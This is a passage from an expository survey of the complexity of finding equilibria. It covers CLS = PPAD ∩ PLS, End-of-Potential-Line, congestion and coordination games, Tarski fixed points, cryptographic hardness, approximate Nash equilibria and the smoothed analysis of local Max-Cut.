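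Suppose that every player has two actions, 0 and 1, and that player i chooses 1 with probability xᵢ. The average potential F is linear in each xᵢ when the other probabilities stay fixed. Its slope in xᵢ is therefore its value at xᵢ = 1 minus its value at xᵢ = 0, which is how much more action 1 earns player i than action 0. A profile is a KKT point for maximizing F if, for every player i,

- the slope in xᵢ is at most 0 whenever xᵢ is below 1, and
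- the slope in xᵢ is at least 0 whenever xᵢ is above 0.

A point is a KKT point of F exactly when each player uses an action only if the other action earns no more. This is Nash's criterion for an equilibrium, so the KKT points of F are exactly the equilibria. With more than two actions, every action in use must have the largest slope, and the proof is the same.

In the coordination game, the slope of F is 3q − 1 in p and 3p − 1 in q. At (A, A) both slopes are 2, but the probabilities can't go above 1. At (B, B) both slopes are −1, but the probabilities can't go below 0.

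The mixed equilibrium is a KKT point of F, but it is a saddle point. Even a pure equilibrium can fail to be a local maximum. If (B, B) pays 0 instead of 1, then F = 2pq, and both slopes are 0 at (B, B), so it is still an equilibrium. But if both players raise their probability of A by t, F rises by 2t².

Gradient ascent searches for KKT points by moving all the probabilities a small step in the direction in which F rises fastest. If the step would leave the set of mixed profiles, the method moves to the nearest point in the set instead. With small enough steps, F rises until the method reaches a KKT point. The step is also a continuous map from the set to itself, so Brouwer's theorem applies to it. Gradient ascent therefore has both the continuity used in Nash's proof and the potential used in Rosenthal's.

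In practice the search stops when it is close enough, which can be defined in two natural ways. The search can stop when a step improves the value by at most ε, as a local search would, or when a step moves the point by at most ε, which makes the point an approximate fixed point. Fearnley and colleagues proved that the two resulting problems are equally hard.

### Solving one of two unrelated problems

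PPAD ∩ PLS, the class of problems that lie in both PPAD and PLS, has a complete problem built from any PPAD-complete problem A and any PLS-complete problem B. The input is an instance of A and an unrelated instance of B, and the task is to solve either one.

This combined problem is in PPAD because we can ignore the instance of B and solve the instance of A, and it is in PLS because we can do the reverse. To see that it is complete for the problems in both classes, let C be any such problem. Since C is in PPAD, a fast translation turns an instance of C into an instance of A, and since C is in PLS, another turns it into an instance of B. Together these form an instance of the combined problem, and a solution to either one can be translated into a solution to the original instance of C.

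Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found this characterization "awkward" because its two halves are unrelated, whereas in a potential game the continuous map and the potential come from the same game.

### Continuous local search

For this reason they defined the class CLS. Its defining problem has two functions on the three-dimensional unit cube, both given by arithmetic circuits. One function, f, sends each point to another point that is supposed to be better. The other, p, gives each point a value, which we now want to make small. The task is to find a point x at which f no longer helps, meaning that

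p(f(x)) ≥ p(x) − ε.

Both functions must be continuous and no steeper than a stated limit λ. No fast test can confirm that they stay within this limit, so a pair of points that violates it also counts as a solution. CLS is the class of search problems that reduce to this one.

The problem becomes PLS-complete if f may be discontinuous, and PPAD-complete if we drop p and ask for an approximate fixed point of f. So CLS lies in PLS, because a continuous f is a special case. It also lies in PPAD, because if f moves a point by less than ε/λ, then p changes by at most ε, so every such approximate fixed point is a solution.

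Both arguments apply to finding the fixed point of a contraction, a function f that multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed c < 1. The potential is p(x) = |f(x) − x|, the distance that f moves x, and each application of f multiplies it by at most c. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou also placed in CLS the problem of finding mixed equilibria in congestion games and in games where players coordinate with their neighbours in a network.

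They conjectured that CLS is strictly smaller than PPAD ∩ PLS. This was natural, because a problem in the intersection may have one proof that uses a continuous map and another that uses a potential, with no visible connection between them. Disproving the conjecture would require combining any End-of-Line instance with any unrelated ITER instance into a single continuous function with a single potential.

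### Two puzzles on one square

In 2020, Fearnley and colleagues constructed a smooth function f on the unit square from an End-of-Line instance and an ITER instance. Every approximate KKT point for minimizing f gives a solution to one of the two instances.

They divide the square into a 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ grid of large squares. Those on the diagonal stand for the nodes of the End-of-Line graph, with the known start at the corner (0, 0). Every arrow from u to v becomes a path from u's square to v's. If v has a larger number than u, the path is green and f falls along it. Otherwise the path is orange and f rises along it. So f falls with distance from the corner on both kinds of path. Everywhere else it falls towards the corner, where the green path from the known start begins.

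f cannot always fall along every arrow, because the arrows may form a cycle and f must return to its original value after going all the way round. With two colours, f has a high or low point on the path wherever green meets orange, which happens at every node whose two neighbours both have larger numbers or both have smaller ones. This creates a KKT point at the node even though no line begins or ends there.

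In the eight-node example, the lines are 1 → 6 → 3 and 7 → 8, and nodes 2 and 4 form a cycle. The function falls along the line from 1 to 6 and rises from 6 to 3, so it has an unwanted KKT point at 6. The cycle has two more, at 2 and 4. The wanted ones are at 3, 7 and 8.

These unwanted solutions are unavoidable, so Fearnley and colleagues hide them. At each meeting point they place a region called the PLS-Labyrinth, which contains a copy of the ITER instance. Inside it, every number u with C(u) > u has its own path. If C(u) has an arrow out, u's path merges into the path for C(u). Otherwise, u's path stops and creates a KKT point. When the arrows are 1 → 3, 3 → 4, 4 → 7 and 5 → 7, the paths for 1 and 3 merge into those for 3 and 4. The paths for 4 and 5 stop, and 4 and 5 are exactly the solutions of ITER. The paths can merge and cross because the places where they begin create no KKT points.

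The labyrinth works only where a green path meets an orange one. Elsewhere it would add unnecessary or easy-to-find KKT points. If it worked anywhere, finding KKT points would presumably be PLS-hard, which nobody expects of a problem in PPAD.

So far f has values and slopes only at the points of a very fine grid. To fill in the rest, the proof uses bicubic interpolation, which fits a smooth polynomial to the values and slopes at the corners of each small square. There are 101 kinds of small square, and symmetry reduces them to four cases. In each case the proof must check that the polynomial adds no new KKT points.

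Finding a KKT point on the square is therefore complete for PPAD ∩ PLS. Since gradient descent is a continuous local search, the problem is also in CLS, so CLS equals PPAD ∩ PLS. The theorem also shows that the problem is as hard in two dimensions as in any higher number, while it is easy in one dimension.

### One line with a potential along it

The other way to combine the two arguments uses only graphs. End-of-Potential-Line is End-of-Line with one more program, which gives every node a number that rises along every arrow, so there are no cycles. A solution is again any end or any beginning other than the known one. The problems that reduce to it form the class EOPL. *Hardness of Continuous Local Search* (Hubáček and Yogev, 2017) introduced an earlier version of this problem and proved that it lies in CLS.

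Fearnley and colleagues conjectured that EOPL is strictly smaller than CLS. Göös, Hollender and colleagues believed this too and spent nine months trying to prove it in the black-box model. In *Further Collapses in TFNP* (2022), they instead proved that EOPL = PPAD ∩ PLS. Their proof uses black-box reductions, so the black-box separation they had sought is impossible. Since EOPL is contained in CLS, the result also gives a simpler proof that CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS.

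The reduction starts with a local search instance and a PPAD instance. The local search instance is a graph on a grid with N rows, where every arrow leads to the next column and several arrows may lead to the same node. The PPAD instance is a pigeonhole problem with K + 1 pigeons and K holes. One program assigns holes to pigeons and another assigns pigeons to holes. A solution is a pigeon or a hole that the two programs fail to match up, and at least one must exist because there are more pigeons than holes.

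The main obstacle is that paths can merge, while End-of-Potential-Line allows only one arrow into each node. The reduction therefore replaces every node of the grid with a block that has N × K entrances and K exits, and reserves K entrances for each node in the previous column. A line can then reach each entrance from only one node, which we can identify from the entrance's name, so checking that node is enough to find the previous step.

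Inside the block, N × K lines have to leave through K exits. Copies of the pigeonhole instance appear to make this possible. Each copy connects K + 1 lines to K lines, so each copy in a chain removes one line. With N = 3 and K = 2, four copies bring six lines down to two. A line must break off somewhere in the chain, but finding the break means finding a pigeon without a hole. If the original node has no arrow out, its block contains no lines, so any line that arrives there stops and gives a solution of the local search instance.

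This leaves many extra beginnings, because a block has lines at all its entrances even if few nodes lead to it. The reduction removes them by adding a mirror image of the graph, with every arrow reversed, before the original, so that the numbers still rise. A beginning v in the original is an end in the mirror image, and an arrow from the mirror image of v to v removes both. The ends of the original are beginnings in the mirror image, but they already count as solutions.

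Doing this for every beginning would also remove the known start. The reduction therefore makes K copies of the whole construction and adds a new start. The new start and the K mirror images of the old start make K + 1 nodes that need an arrow out, while the K copies of the old start each need an arrow in. The pigeonhole instance supplies these arrows, and any missing arrow gives a solution to that instance.

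So if a search problem has one existence proof by parity and another by local search, it also has a single proof that uses one line along which a potential rises, even if the two original proofs share no structure. This line is in a new graph. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the potential rises along the original PPAD line, such as a Lemke–Howson path in a potential game. A later hardness proof can start from this one line instead of two unrelated instances.

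### Mixed equilibria in congestion games

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) proved in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, by a reduction from gradient descent on the square. Until then, all the known complete problems for CLS or PPAD ∩ PLS had programs or circuits as input.

It is tempting to let two players choose the coordinates of a point x and pay both of them φ(x), the function to be maximized. But if they mix, there may be no single point to read off. So two more players choose a second point y, and all four earn

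−|x − y|² + εφ(x).

The first term rewards each pair for staying close to the other, which keeps all their choices close to one point even if they mix. If φ rises in some direction there, the first pair gains by moving slightly in that direction. The gain grows in proportion to the step and the loss from the distance grows with its square, so the gain exceeds the loss when the step is short enough.

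Each of these players has infinitely many actions, so Babichenko and Rubinstein replace them with players who each choose one binary digit. Moving from 0111 to 1000 is a small step but changes four digits, and no player gains by changing one digit alone. An additional "veto player" can override the last digits with 0111… or 1000…, so that a single player can make the move. Other players act as the gates of a circuit that computes φ. The payoffs shrink from each gate to the next, so every gate player gains more by computing correctly than by suiting the next gate.

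Each payoff in the resulting game is a sum of terms that each involve five players, and the players in a term all receive the same amount from it. The construction left open whether the problem stays hard if payoffs come only from pairs of players, and whether it stays hard if the players are drivers in a road network.

### Pairs of players and linear delays

In September 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues settled both questions in their paper on network congestion and coordination games. In a pairwise coordination game, the players are the nodes of a graph, and each edge is a two-player game that gives both players the same payoff. Each player chooses one action, plays it on all their edges, and earns the sum of the payoffs. The total payoff over all edges is an exact potential. Finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete, and Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium,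 pure or mixed, is CLS-complete even if every player has only two actions.

The proof starts from the problem of finding a KKT point of a quadratic polynomial, which was already known to be CLS-complete when each variable ranges from 0 to 1. The average potential of a pairwise game is also quadratic, but it contains only products of different players' probabilities, so the proof has to remove the squared terms from the polynomial.

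The difficulty already appears with one variable. The only KKT point for minimizing p(z) = z² − z is z = 1/2. Replacing z with two copies, x and y, gives the function 2xy − x − y, which equals 2p(z) when x = y = z. This function has a KKT point at (1/2, 1/2), but also at (0, 1) and (1, 0), where x and y differ. Choosing another polynomial without squares can't remove all such corner solutions, because it would still have a minimum at a corner, where every variable is 0 or 1, and p has no KKT point at 0 or 1.

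Anagnostides and colleagues therefore use the corners differently. A local search on a fine grid can also minimize p, by moving one variable by one grid step whenever this lowers p. On the grid 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, p equals 0, −2/9, −2/9 and 0, so the search stops at 1/3 or 2/3. Finer grids bring it closer to 1/2, and a fast rounding method turns a close enough answer into an exact KKT point. Like every local search, this one reduces to local Max-Cut, whose potential has no squared terms and whose solutions are corners.

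The final potential contains the Max-Cut problem and many two-copy versions of p. A pair of control variables, which are equal at every KKT point, connects each bit of the cut to one two-copy version. The same quantity R enters the slope of the controls and the force that drives the two copies apart. There are two cases:

- If some control lies strictly between 0 and 1, its slope must be 0, which makes R equal to 0. The two copies then agree, and their common value is a KKT point of p.
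- If every control is 0 or 1, the signs of the quantities R ensure that changing any one bit doesn't improve the cut. The bits then encode a grid point from which we can recover a KKT point of p.

Every KKT point of the final potential therefore leads back to a KKT point of p. The pure equilibria of the corresponding game always fall under the case where the controls are 0 or 1, so they are solutions of the local search. Fearnley and colleagues also used an either-or argument, but each of their two cases solves a different, unrelated instance, while both cases here solve the same one.

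Anagnostides and colleagues adapt the construction of Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking to turn pairwise games into road networks. A player's two actions become two routes through a grid of roads, and each route of one player shares one road with each route of another. Two drivers who meet on a shared road face a longer delay if the players would earn less from that pair of actions. Any route other than a player's two is worse for that player, no matter what the other drivers do.

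The delay on every road is proportional to the number of drivers on it, but the construction needs some roads with a nearly constant delay z. For each of these, the proof adds K = 16N³ drivers who have no other route, where N is the number of original players, and sets the delay for k drivers to zk/(K + 1). One more driver then hardly changes the delay.

Allowing mixed equilibria changes the search problem in these networks from PLS-complete to CLS-complete. This makes the search easier only if CLS is smaller than PLS, as most researchers believe. Even then, the search isn't easy unless every problem in CLS is.

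### Symmetric equilibria

For two players with a common payoff table, we can find a pure equilibrium by choosing the largest entry. But if the game is symmetric, we may want an equilibrium in which both players use the same mixed strategy. Nash's theorem on symmetries guarantees that one exists, and Ghosh and Hollender (2024) proved in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* that finding one is CLS-complete.

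In the earlier game, both players earn 1 if their letters differ and 0 if they match. If each chooses A with probability p, the average payoff is 2p(1 − p). Its only KKT point is p = 1/2, which is the symmetric equilibrium, so the pure equilibria (A, B) and (B, A) are not among its KKT points. In general, the symmetric equilibria are the KKT points of the average payoff as a function of the players' shared strategy. Because this function contains squared probabilities, it need not have a KKT point at a corner.

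Earlier results for special kinds of two-player games had shown that finding an equilibrium is either PPAD-complete or solvable in polynomial time. Ghosh and Hollender note that theirs is the first natural kind for which the difficulty is known to fall between the two. It also falls between them for imitation games in which the mover's payoff table is symmetric, although the problem is PPAD-complete for imitation games in general.

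### Tarski's theorem and supermodular games

Some games have equilibria for another reason, Alfred Tarski's fixed point theorem. Let x and y be lists of d whole numbers from 1 to N, and write x ≤ y if each number in x is at most the number in the same position in y. A function f from these lists to themselves is monotone if f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x ≤ y. Tarski's theorem implies that every such function has a fixed point.

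The proof applies f repeatedly, starting from the lowest point, (1, …, 1). The first step can't lower any coordinate, and by monotonicity no later step can either. Each step raises at least one coordinate until the process reaches a fixed point, which takes at most d(N − 1) steps.

Economists use the theorem for supermodular games, in which a player's best reply rises when the other players raise their strategies. For example, suppose two shops set prices from 1 to 10, and each shop's best reply to the other's price q is 2 plus half of q, rounded down. From (1, 1), the best replies lead to (2, 2) and then (3, 3), where they stay. From (10, 10), they lead through (7, 7) and (5, 5) to (4, 4), where they also stay. Both (3, 3) and (4, 4) are pure equilibria.

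Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*, showed that finding an equilibrium of a supermodular game is essentially as hard as finding a Tarski fixed point, when the game is given by a program for its best replies and the fixed point problem by a program for its monotone function. They also proved that the fixed point problem lies in PLS. This fits the short proof, in which the sum of the coordinates acts as a potential along the steps from the lowest point.

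The problem also lies in PPAD, which was a surprise because a monotone function on a grid can jump and so doesn't meet the conditions of Brouwer's theorem. The proof reduces the problem to a series of Brouwer problems, each of which may depend on the answers to earlier ones. Samuel Buss and Alan Johnson had shown that a single PPAD problem can always replace such a series. The collapse theorems then imply that finding a Tarski fixed point reduces to End-of-Potential-Line.

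The results above concern finding any fixed point, but finding the lowest one is NP-hard even in one dimension. For a logical formula with n variables, each whole number x from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 can represent a setting of the variables. Let f(x) = x if the setting makes the formula true and f(x) = x + 1 if it doesn't, and let f(2ⁿ) = 2ⁿ. This function is monotone, and its lowest fixed point is 2ⁿ exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Finding some fixed point of f is easy, because 2ⁿ is always one.

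Nobody has shown that finding a Tarski fixed point is CLS-complete. *The Mystery Deepens* (2026) groups this problem with certain contraction problems that are also in EOPL, and describes recent algorithms for these problems as a sign that they have more structure than researchers had thought.

### Evidence from cryptography

CLS lies inside both PPAD and PLS, so a fast algorithm for either class would solve every problem in CLS. Any evidence that CLS is hard is therefore evidence that finding Nash equilibria in general games and finding pure equilibria in potential games are both hard. The strongest evidence comes from cryptography, where researchers have shown that a fast algorithm for CLS would solve problems designed to be hard.

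Hubáček and Yogev did this with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour was scrambled. Proofs of this kind often use a long line of computation steps together with a verifier, a program that checks whether a given node is the i-th node on the line. With a verifier, we can attach a counter to each node of an End-of-Line graph and discard every node whose counter is wrong, so the counter becomes a potential.

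Later work replaced obfuscation with assumptions from public-key cryptography. These proofs show hardness even for UEOPL, a subclass of EOPL in which evidence of a second line also counts as a solution. But no proof derives the hardness of PPAD or PLS from just the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

PPAD and PLS are both hard on average relative to a random oracle (a table of random answers), and *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* uses the "solve either one" problem to show that CLS is too. Suppose a fast algorithm, given a random pair of a hard PPAD instance and a hard PLS instance, could solve one of them with probability 2/3. Then it would solve the PPAD instance with probability at least 1/3 or the PLS instance with probability at least 1/3. In the first case, anyone with a PPAD instance could generate a PLS instance, run the algorithm on the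 pair and solve the PPAD instance with probability at least 1/3, which contradicts the hardness of PPAD. The second case contradicts the hardness of PLS in the same way.

This argument needs instances that are hard on average. If we know only that PPAD and PLS each contain some hard instances, an algorithm might still handle every pair of one PPAD instance and one PLS instance by solving the easier of the two.

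By contrast, the same paper shows that polynomially many queries to a random table are enough to solve UEOPL instances, although the computation between queries may be slow. The paper's hardness proof for PPAD is thus the first that doesn't go through UEOPL. It is still open whether a standard cryptographic assumption can replace the random table.

There is now such evidence for Tarski fixed points too. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) gives a chain of reductions from UEOPL to the problem of finding a Tarski fixed point, so the assumptions that make UEOPL hard also rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem. By the equivalence that Etessami and colleagues proved, the same is true of finding an equilibrium of a supermodular game whose best replies are given by a program.

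## Does the difficulty remain if an approximate equilibrium is enough?

Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is fast in games with an exact potential, unless ε is extremely small. In general games, it seems to stay hard even when ε is a constant. Except where noted, payoffs here lie between 0 and 1, so an ε of 0.01 is 1% of the largest possible gain.

### Counting the moves in a potential game

Take an n-player game with an exact potential and payoffs between 0 and 1. We can get from any profile to any other by switching the players one at a time. Each switch changes the potential by the mover's change in payoff, which is at most 1, so the potential varies by at most n over the whole game. If players move one at a time, and only when they gain at least ε, every move raises the potential by at least ε. The moves therefore stop after at most n/ε steps, at a pure ε-Nash equilibrium. With 100 players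 and ε = 0.01, that is at most 10,000 moves.

This bounds the number of moves, not the time each one takes. We also need a fast way to find a player who can gain ε, or to confirm that there is none. That is easy if every player has a short list of actions and a computer can work out payoffs quickly. It is also easy for drivers, because a shortest-path algorithm finds a driver's best route. But suppose a game's only player sets the variables of a logical formula and earns 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. One move is enough to reach equilibrium, but finding that move means solving satisfiability.

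The potential must also be exact. An ordinal potential may rise by only a tiny amount with each move, even when the player gains a lot, so large gains don't limit the number of moves. In the party affiliation game, with payoffs rescaled to 0, 1/2 and 1, every improving move gains 1, so for any ε below 1 a pure ε-Nash equilibrium is an exact one. If all the players are enemies, finding one is the same as solving local Max-Cut, which is PLS-complete.

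### Why hard local search needs tiny numbers

The same counting argument applies to continuous local search. Its value function p is defined on the unit cube and is no steeper than λ. No two points of the cube are more than √3 apart, so p varies by at most √3 × λ. If each step lowers p by more than ε, the search must stop within √3 × λ/ε steps. For λ = 10 and ε = 0.001, the limit is about 17,000 steps.

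Hard instances therefore need an ε that is exponentially small compared with λ. Such an ε is still short to write in binary, and it allows exponentially many steps. In a hard instance of the gradient descent problem on the square, for example, some path crosses exponentially many of the grid's small squares. The total fall along the path is limited, so the function falls by an exponentially small amount in most of those squares. The hardness proofs for games similarly use payoffs that shrink from each gate to the next or clauses whose weights differ enormously.

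Finding an approximate fixed point in the plane is also hard only when ε is tiny, since otherwise we could check every point of a grid. But a grid with 1/ε points per side has (1/ε)ᵈ points in d dimensions, which grows exponentially with d, and without a potential we can't bound the search by counting steps instead.

Games with many players have many dimensions, and for them a potential function can make the problem easier even when ε is constant. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the exact threshold that Argyrios Deligkas and colleagues found, using Pure-Circuit, for graphical games with two actions per player. Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium in these games is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 1/2. At 1/2 it is trivial, because a player who mixes evenly earns the average of two payoffs, which is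 at most 1/2 below the better one. If such a game has an exact potential, n/ε moves are enough to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε.

### A quasi-polynomial method for two players

Potential games with two players and a full payoff table are easy to solve, so the open questions concern general games. Chen, Deng and Teng proved PPAD-completeness when ε shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. Their theorem does not cover a constant such as ε = 0.1, for which there is a faster method.

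Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game has an ε-Nash equilibrium simple enough to find by trial and error. Suppose each player has N actions, and let (x, y) be an exact equilibrium, which exists by Nash's theorem even though we don't know it. Draw k actions at random from x and k from y. Let x′ be the strategy that chooses uniformly among the draws from x, and y′ the one that chooses uniformly among the draws from y.

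1. The payoff of any row action against y′ is an average of k independent draws, and the mean of each draw is the action's payoff against y. By a standard inequality for averages, the two payoffs differ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2). The same holds for column actions and x′.
2. The players have 2N actions between them. If k is more than 2 ln(4N)/ε², there is a positive probability that no action is off by more than ε/2, so some draw has this property.
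3. Every action in x′ comes from x, so it is a best reply to y. Against y′ it earns at most ε/2 less than it did before, and no other action earns more than ε/2 above the old best payoff. The row player can therefore gain at most ε, and so can the column player.

For a million actions per player and ε = 0.1, k = 3,041 draws are enough. The algorithm checks every pair of lists of k actions. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) gives the bounds as O((log N)/ε²) actions per player and a running time of N^O((log N)/ε²), where O(…) means "at most a constant times". For constant ε the exponent grows only like log N, so the running time is quasi-polynomial, which is between polynomial and exponential.

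The method uses Nash's theorem only to know that the search will succeed, and never computes a fixed point or follows a path.

### Evidence that nothing much faster exists

If finding an ε-approximate equilibrium were PPAD-complete for some constant ε, the method of Lipton and colleagues would solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time, which few researchers expect. The evidence against a polynomial-time method for every constant ε therefore rests on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD. It states that solving End-of-Line takes time 2ⁿ, up to polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, where n is the combined length of the programs S and P.

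*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proves that, under this assumption, the search takes time N^((log N)^(1−o(1))) for some constant ε, where o(1) is a quantity that tends to 0. This nearly matches the upper bound.

The game in such a proof has to be much larger than the End-of-Line instance, and Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had earlier shown how that can happen. In the reduction to two players, each representative names one of its m clients at a time, so the gadgets contribute payoffs of only about 1/m, which is much smaller than a constant ε when m is large.

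Suppose each representative instead names a block of √m clients and an action for each of them. Two blocks contain m pairs of clients. Each client interacts with only a few others, so on average a constant number of these pairs interact, and the gadgets' payoffs no longer vanish. The table is larger, however. With 100 clients and blocks of 10, a representative has 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 actions instead of 200. In general N is about 2^√m, so N^(log N) is about 2ᵐ. An algorithm that solved the game in much less than N^(log N) time would therefore solve the original problem in much less than 2ᵐ time.

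This argument needs the clients' game to be hard even if a small fraction of the clients play badly. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) states the corresponding conjecture, called PCP for PPAD, that for some constant error it is PPAD-hard to find values for a circuit that satisfy all but a small constant fraction of its gates. Rubinstein's 2016 theorem does not rely on this conjecture, which OpenAI proved in September 2026. Golowich used the conjecture and ETH for PPAD to show that the running time of Lipton and colleagues' algorithm is also close to optimal when ε shrinks with N, as long as ε stays well above 1/√N. That bound now depends only on ETH for PPAD.

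The original exponential time hypothesis, which concerns satisfiability, is false. For formulas with n variables and three variables per clause, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and a computer has checked the proof. OpenAI found such an algorithm independently. Deng and colleagues point out that these algorithms save only polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, which ETH for PPAD already allows. But an algorithm for satisfiability with an exponent of, say, n^0.99 would refute ETH for PPAD, because we can write an End-of-Line instance as a satisfiability formula whose length is nearly proportional to that of S and P.

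### Which constants are within reach

Rubinstein's constant is very small, and polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger ones. An error of 1/2 takes three steps:

1. Pick any row action a.
2. Let b be the column player's best reply to a, and let c be the row player's best reply to b.
3. The row player mixes evenly between a and c, and the column player plays b.

The row player plays a best reply half the time, so they lose at most 1/2. The column player's b is a best reply to a, so they can lose only when the row player chooses c, which happens half the time, so they also lose at most 1/2.

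Better algorithms start by making small changes to the strategies to reduce the larger of the two players' possible gains. This quantity is 0 exactly at an equilibrium, but unlike with a potential, the descent can stop at a point where no small change lowers it and a player could still gain a lot. Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis combined the strategies at such a point with others that the descent computes and guaranteed an error of 0.3393. This remained the best guarantee for fifteen years, until another group refined the method to reach 1/3. Li and Li's *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (October 2026) lowered it to about 0.30954 by mixing the strategies differently. These three guarantees all carry an extra error that can be made as small as we like by running the algorithm longer. For symmetric games, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate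 Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) finds a symmetric approximate equilibrium with any error above 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. Nobody knows the smallest error between Rubinstein's constant and 0.30954 that polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee for two players.

The guarantees get worse with more players. The best guarantee for three players is an error of 1/2, again with a small extra error. A general method turns an error of α for r players into 1/(2 − α) for r + 1 players, which gives 2/3 for four players and 3/4 for five. As the number of players grows, the error approaches 1, which is a trivial guarantee because every profile satisfies it.

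Deng and colleagues show that this is probably unavoidable. For every constant ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time, assuming ETH for PPAD. Their reduction starts from a game where finding an equilibrium is hard even with some small constant error, and builds a game with many more players. Each new player submits a list of t pure profiles of the old game, one per round. In each round, a filter cuts the total weight of the lists to a fixed fraction q of what it was, removing weight from lists whose current profile scores poorly against the others. A player earns 1 if their list never loses weight and 0 otherwise, so the average payoff is at most qᵗ, which is close to 0 for large t.

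Suppose the new players' strategies don't reveal an approximate equilibrium of the old game. Then in every round a substantial share of the weight lies on profiles that score clearly below the best one. A player who submitted the best-scoring profile in each round would almost always keep their full weight and earn close to 1. Every player could then gain nearly 1 on average, so their strategies can't form an ε-Nash equilibrium. Every ε-Nash equilibrium of the new game therefore yields an approximate equilibrium of the old one. The proof still works if a fixed fraction of the players, however close to 1, play arbitrarily badly.

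### Relative error

An additive error measures every player's gain on the same scale. Suppose the largest possible cost in a congestion game is 1,000,000, and we divide all costs by it to apply the n/ε bound. With ε = 0.01, an approximate equilibrium then allows any player to have a possible saving of up to 10,000, so a driver may stay on a route that costs 5,000 when another would cost 5. A relative error rules this out. In an α-approximate equilibrium, no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of α.

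The counting argument doesn't carry over. A driver who cuts their cost from 10 to 4 lowers the potential by only 6, and the potential may be enormous because of other drivers' costs. Alexander Skopalik and Berthold Vöcking proved that finding an α-approximate pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete for every α > 1 if the delay functions are arbitrary.

If the error is measured relative to the potential, the search becomes easy again, but the result is less useful. Suppose the potential is a whole number of at most 2⁵⁰ and every step lowers it by at least 1%. Then the search stops within about 3,450 steps, at a point where no player can lower their own cost by more than 1% of the potential. That amount may be far larger than some players' total cost. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020) makes this distinction between an approximate local optimum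 and an approximate equilibrium.

Restricting the delays helps more. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with an approximation factor just above 2 for linear delays and d^O(d) for polynomial delays of degree d. But *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays* (2011) shows that the problem is PLS-complete when delays have mixed signs, even if all players have the same strategies and adding one user can't change a delay too abruptly.

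Finding an approximate equilibrium in a general game is also harder when the error is relative rather than additive. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) cites a theorem of Daskalakis that finding an equilibrium with constant relative error is PPAD-hard for two players, whereas a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm exists for constant additive error.

### Small random changes to the payoffs

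A worst-case instance may be hard only because its numbers fit together more precisely than is plausible in practice. Smoothed analysis tests for this by letting an opponent choose the instance, adding a little random noise to each number, and finding the algorithm's average running time. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice despite taking exponential time in the worst case.

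Adding noise to the payoffs doesn't make two-player equilibria easy to find. If the noise changes each payoff by at most σ, a player's gain from switching strategies changes by at most 2σ, so an exact equilibrium of the noisy game is a 2σ-Nash equilibrium of the original. An algorithm that solved noisy games quickly would therefore also find approximate equilibria quickly. Chen, Deng and Teng conclude that no algorithm finds these equilibria in smoothed polynomial time unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD.

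For noise of constant size, this argument can rule out only polynomial time, because the approximate problem has a quasi-polynomial algorithm. *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (2020) proves the stronger result that, with payoffs between −1 and 1, there is a constant ε such that finding an equilibrium of the noisy game is PPAD-hard under randomized reductions, for any distribution of noise between −ε and ε. The noisy problem can be harder than the approximate one because most approximate equilibria of the original game are not equilibria of the noisy game.

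Local Max-Cut is different because its usual algorithm can take exponentially many steps in the worst case, but not on average when the edge weights are noisy. The algorithm, called FLIP like the circuit problem, moves one node at a time to the other group whenever this increases the cut. The bounds on its average number of steps depend on φ, the highest probability density the random weights may have. Less noise means a larger φ, and a weight drawn uniformly from an interval of length 0.01 has φ = 100.

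| Graph with n nodes | Smoothed bound on the number of moves |
|---|---|
| any graph | φ × n^O(√log n) |
| every pair of nodes joined | O(φ × n^7.83) |
| each node has at most about log n neighbours | polynomial |

*Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) proved the bound for arbitrary graphs, improving an earlier exponent of O(log n). *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018) proved the bound for complete graphs, where the previous bound was O(φ⁵ × n^15.1).

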